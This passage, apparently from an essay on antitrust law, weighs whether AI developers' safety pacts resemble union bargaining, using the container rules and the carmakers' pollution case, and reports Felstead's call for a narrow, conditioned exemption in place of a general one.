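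This difference is smaller when a union bargains with a whole industry. If every employer accepts the same costly clause, all of them can raise prices, and customers take no part in the bargaining either. The container rules also took work from truckers and warehouse staff who had no say in them. But employers in industry-wide talks still usually want to limit their labor costs, while developers in a pact may want the restriction because it saves them money.

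Harm to third parties is a good reason to limit a dangerous product, but it does not show that the companies selling it should set the limit. Pollution harms outsiders too, and the carmakers' case shows the risk of letting competitors decide together how quickly to reduce it. The labor rationale would more naturally support bargaining rights for an organization that the people at risk could control. If everyone is at risk, that organization would be hard to distinguish from a government. Felstead wants the law to allow some safety cooperation but rejects a "general dispensation from antitrust law" for AI developers, and asks instead for a narrow mechanism with conditions against ordinary collusion.
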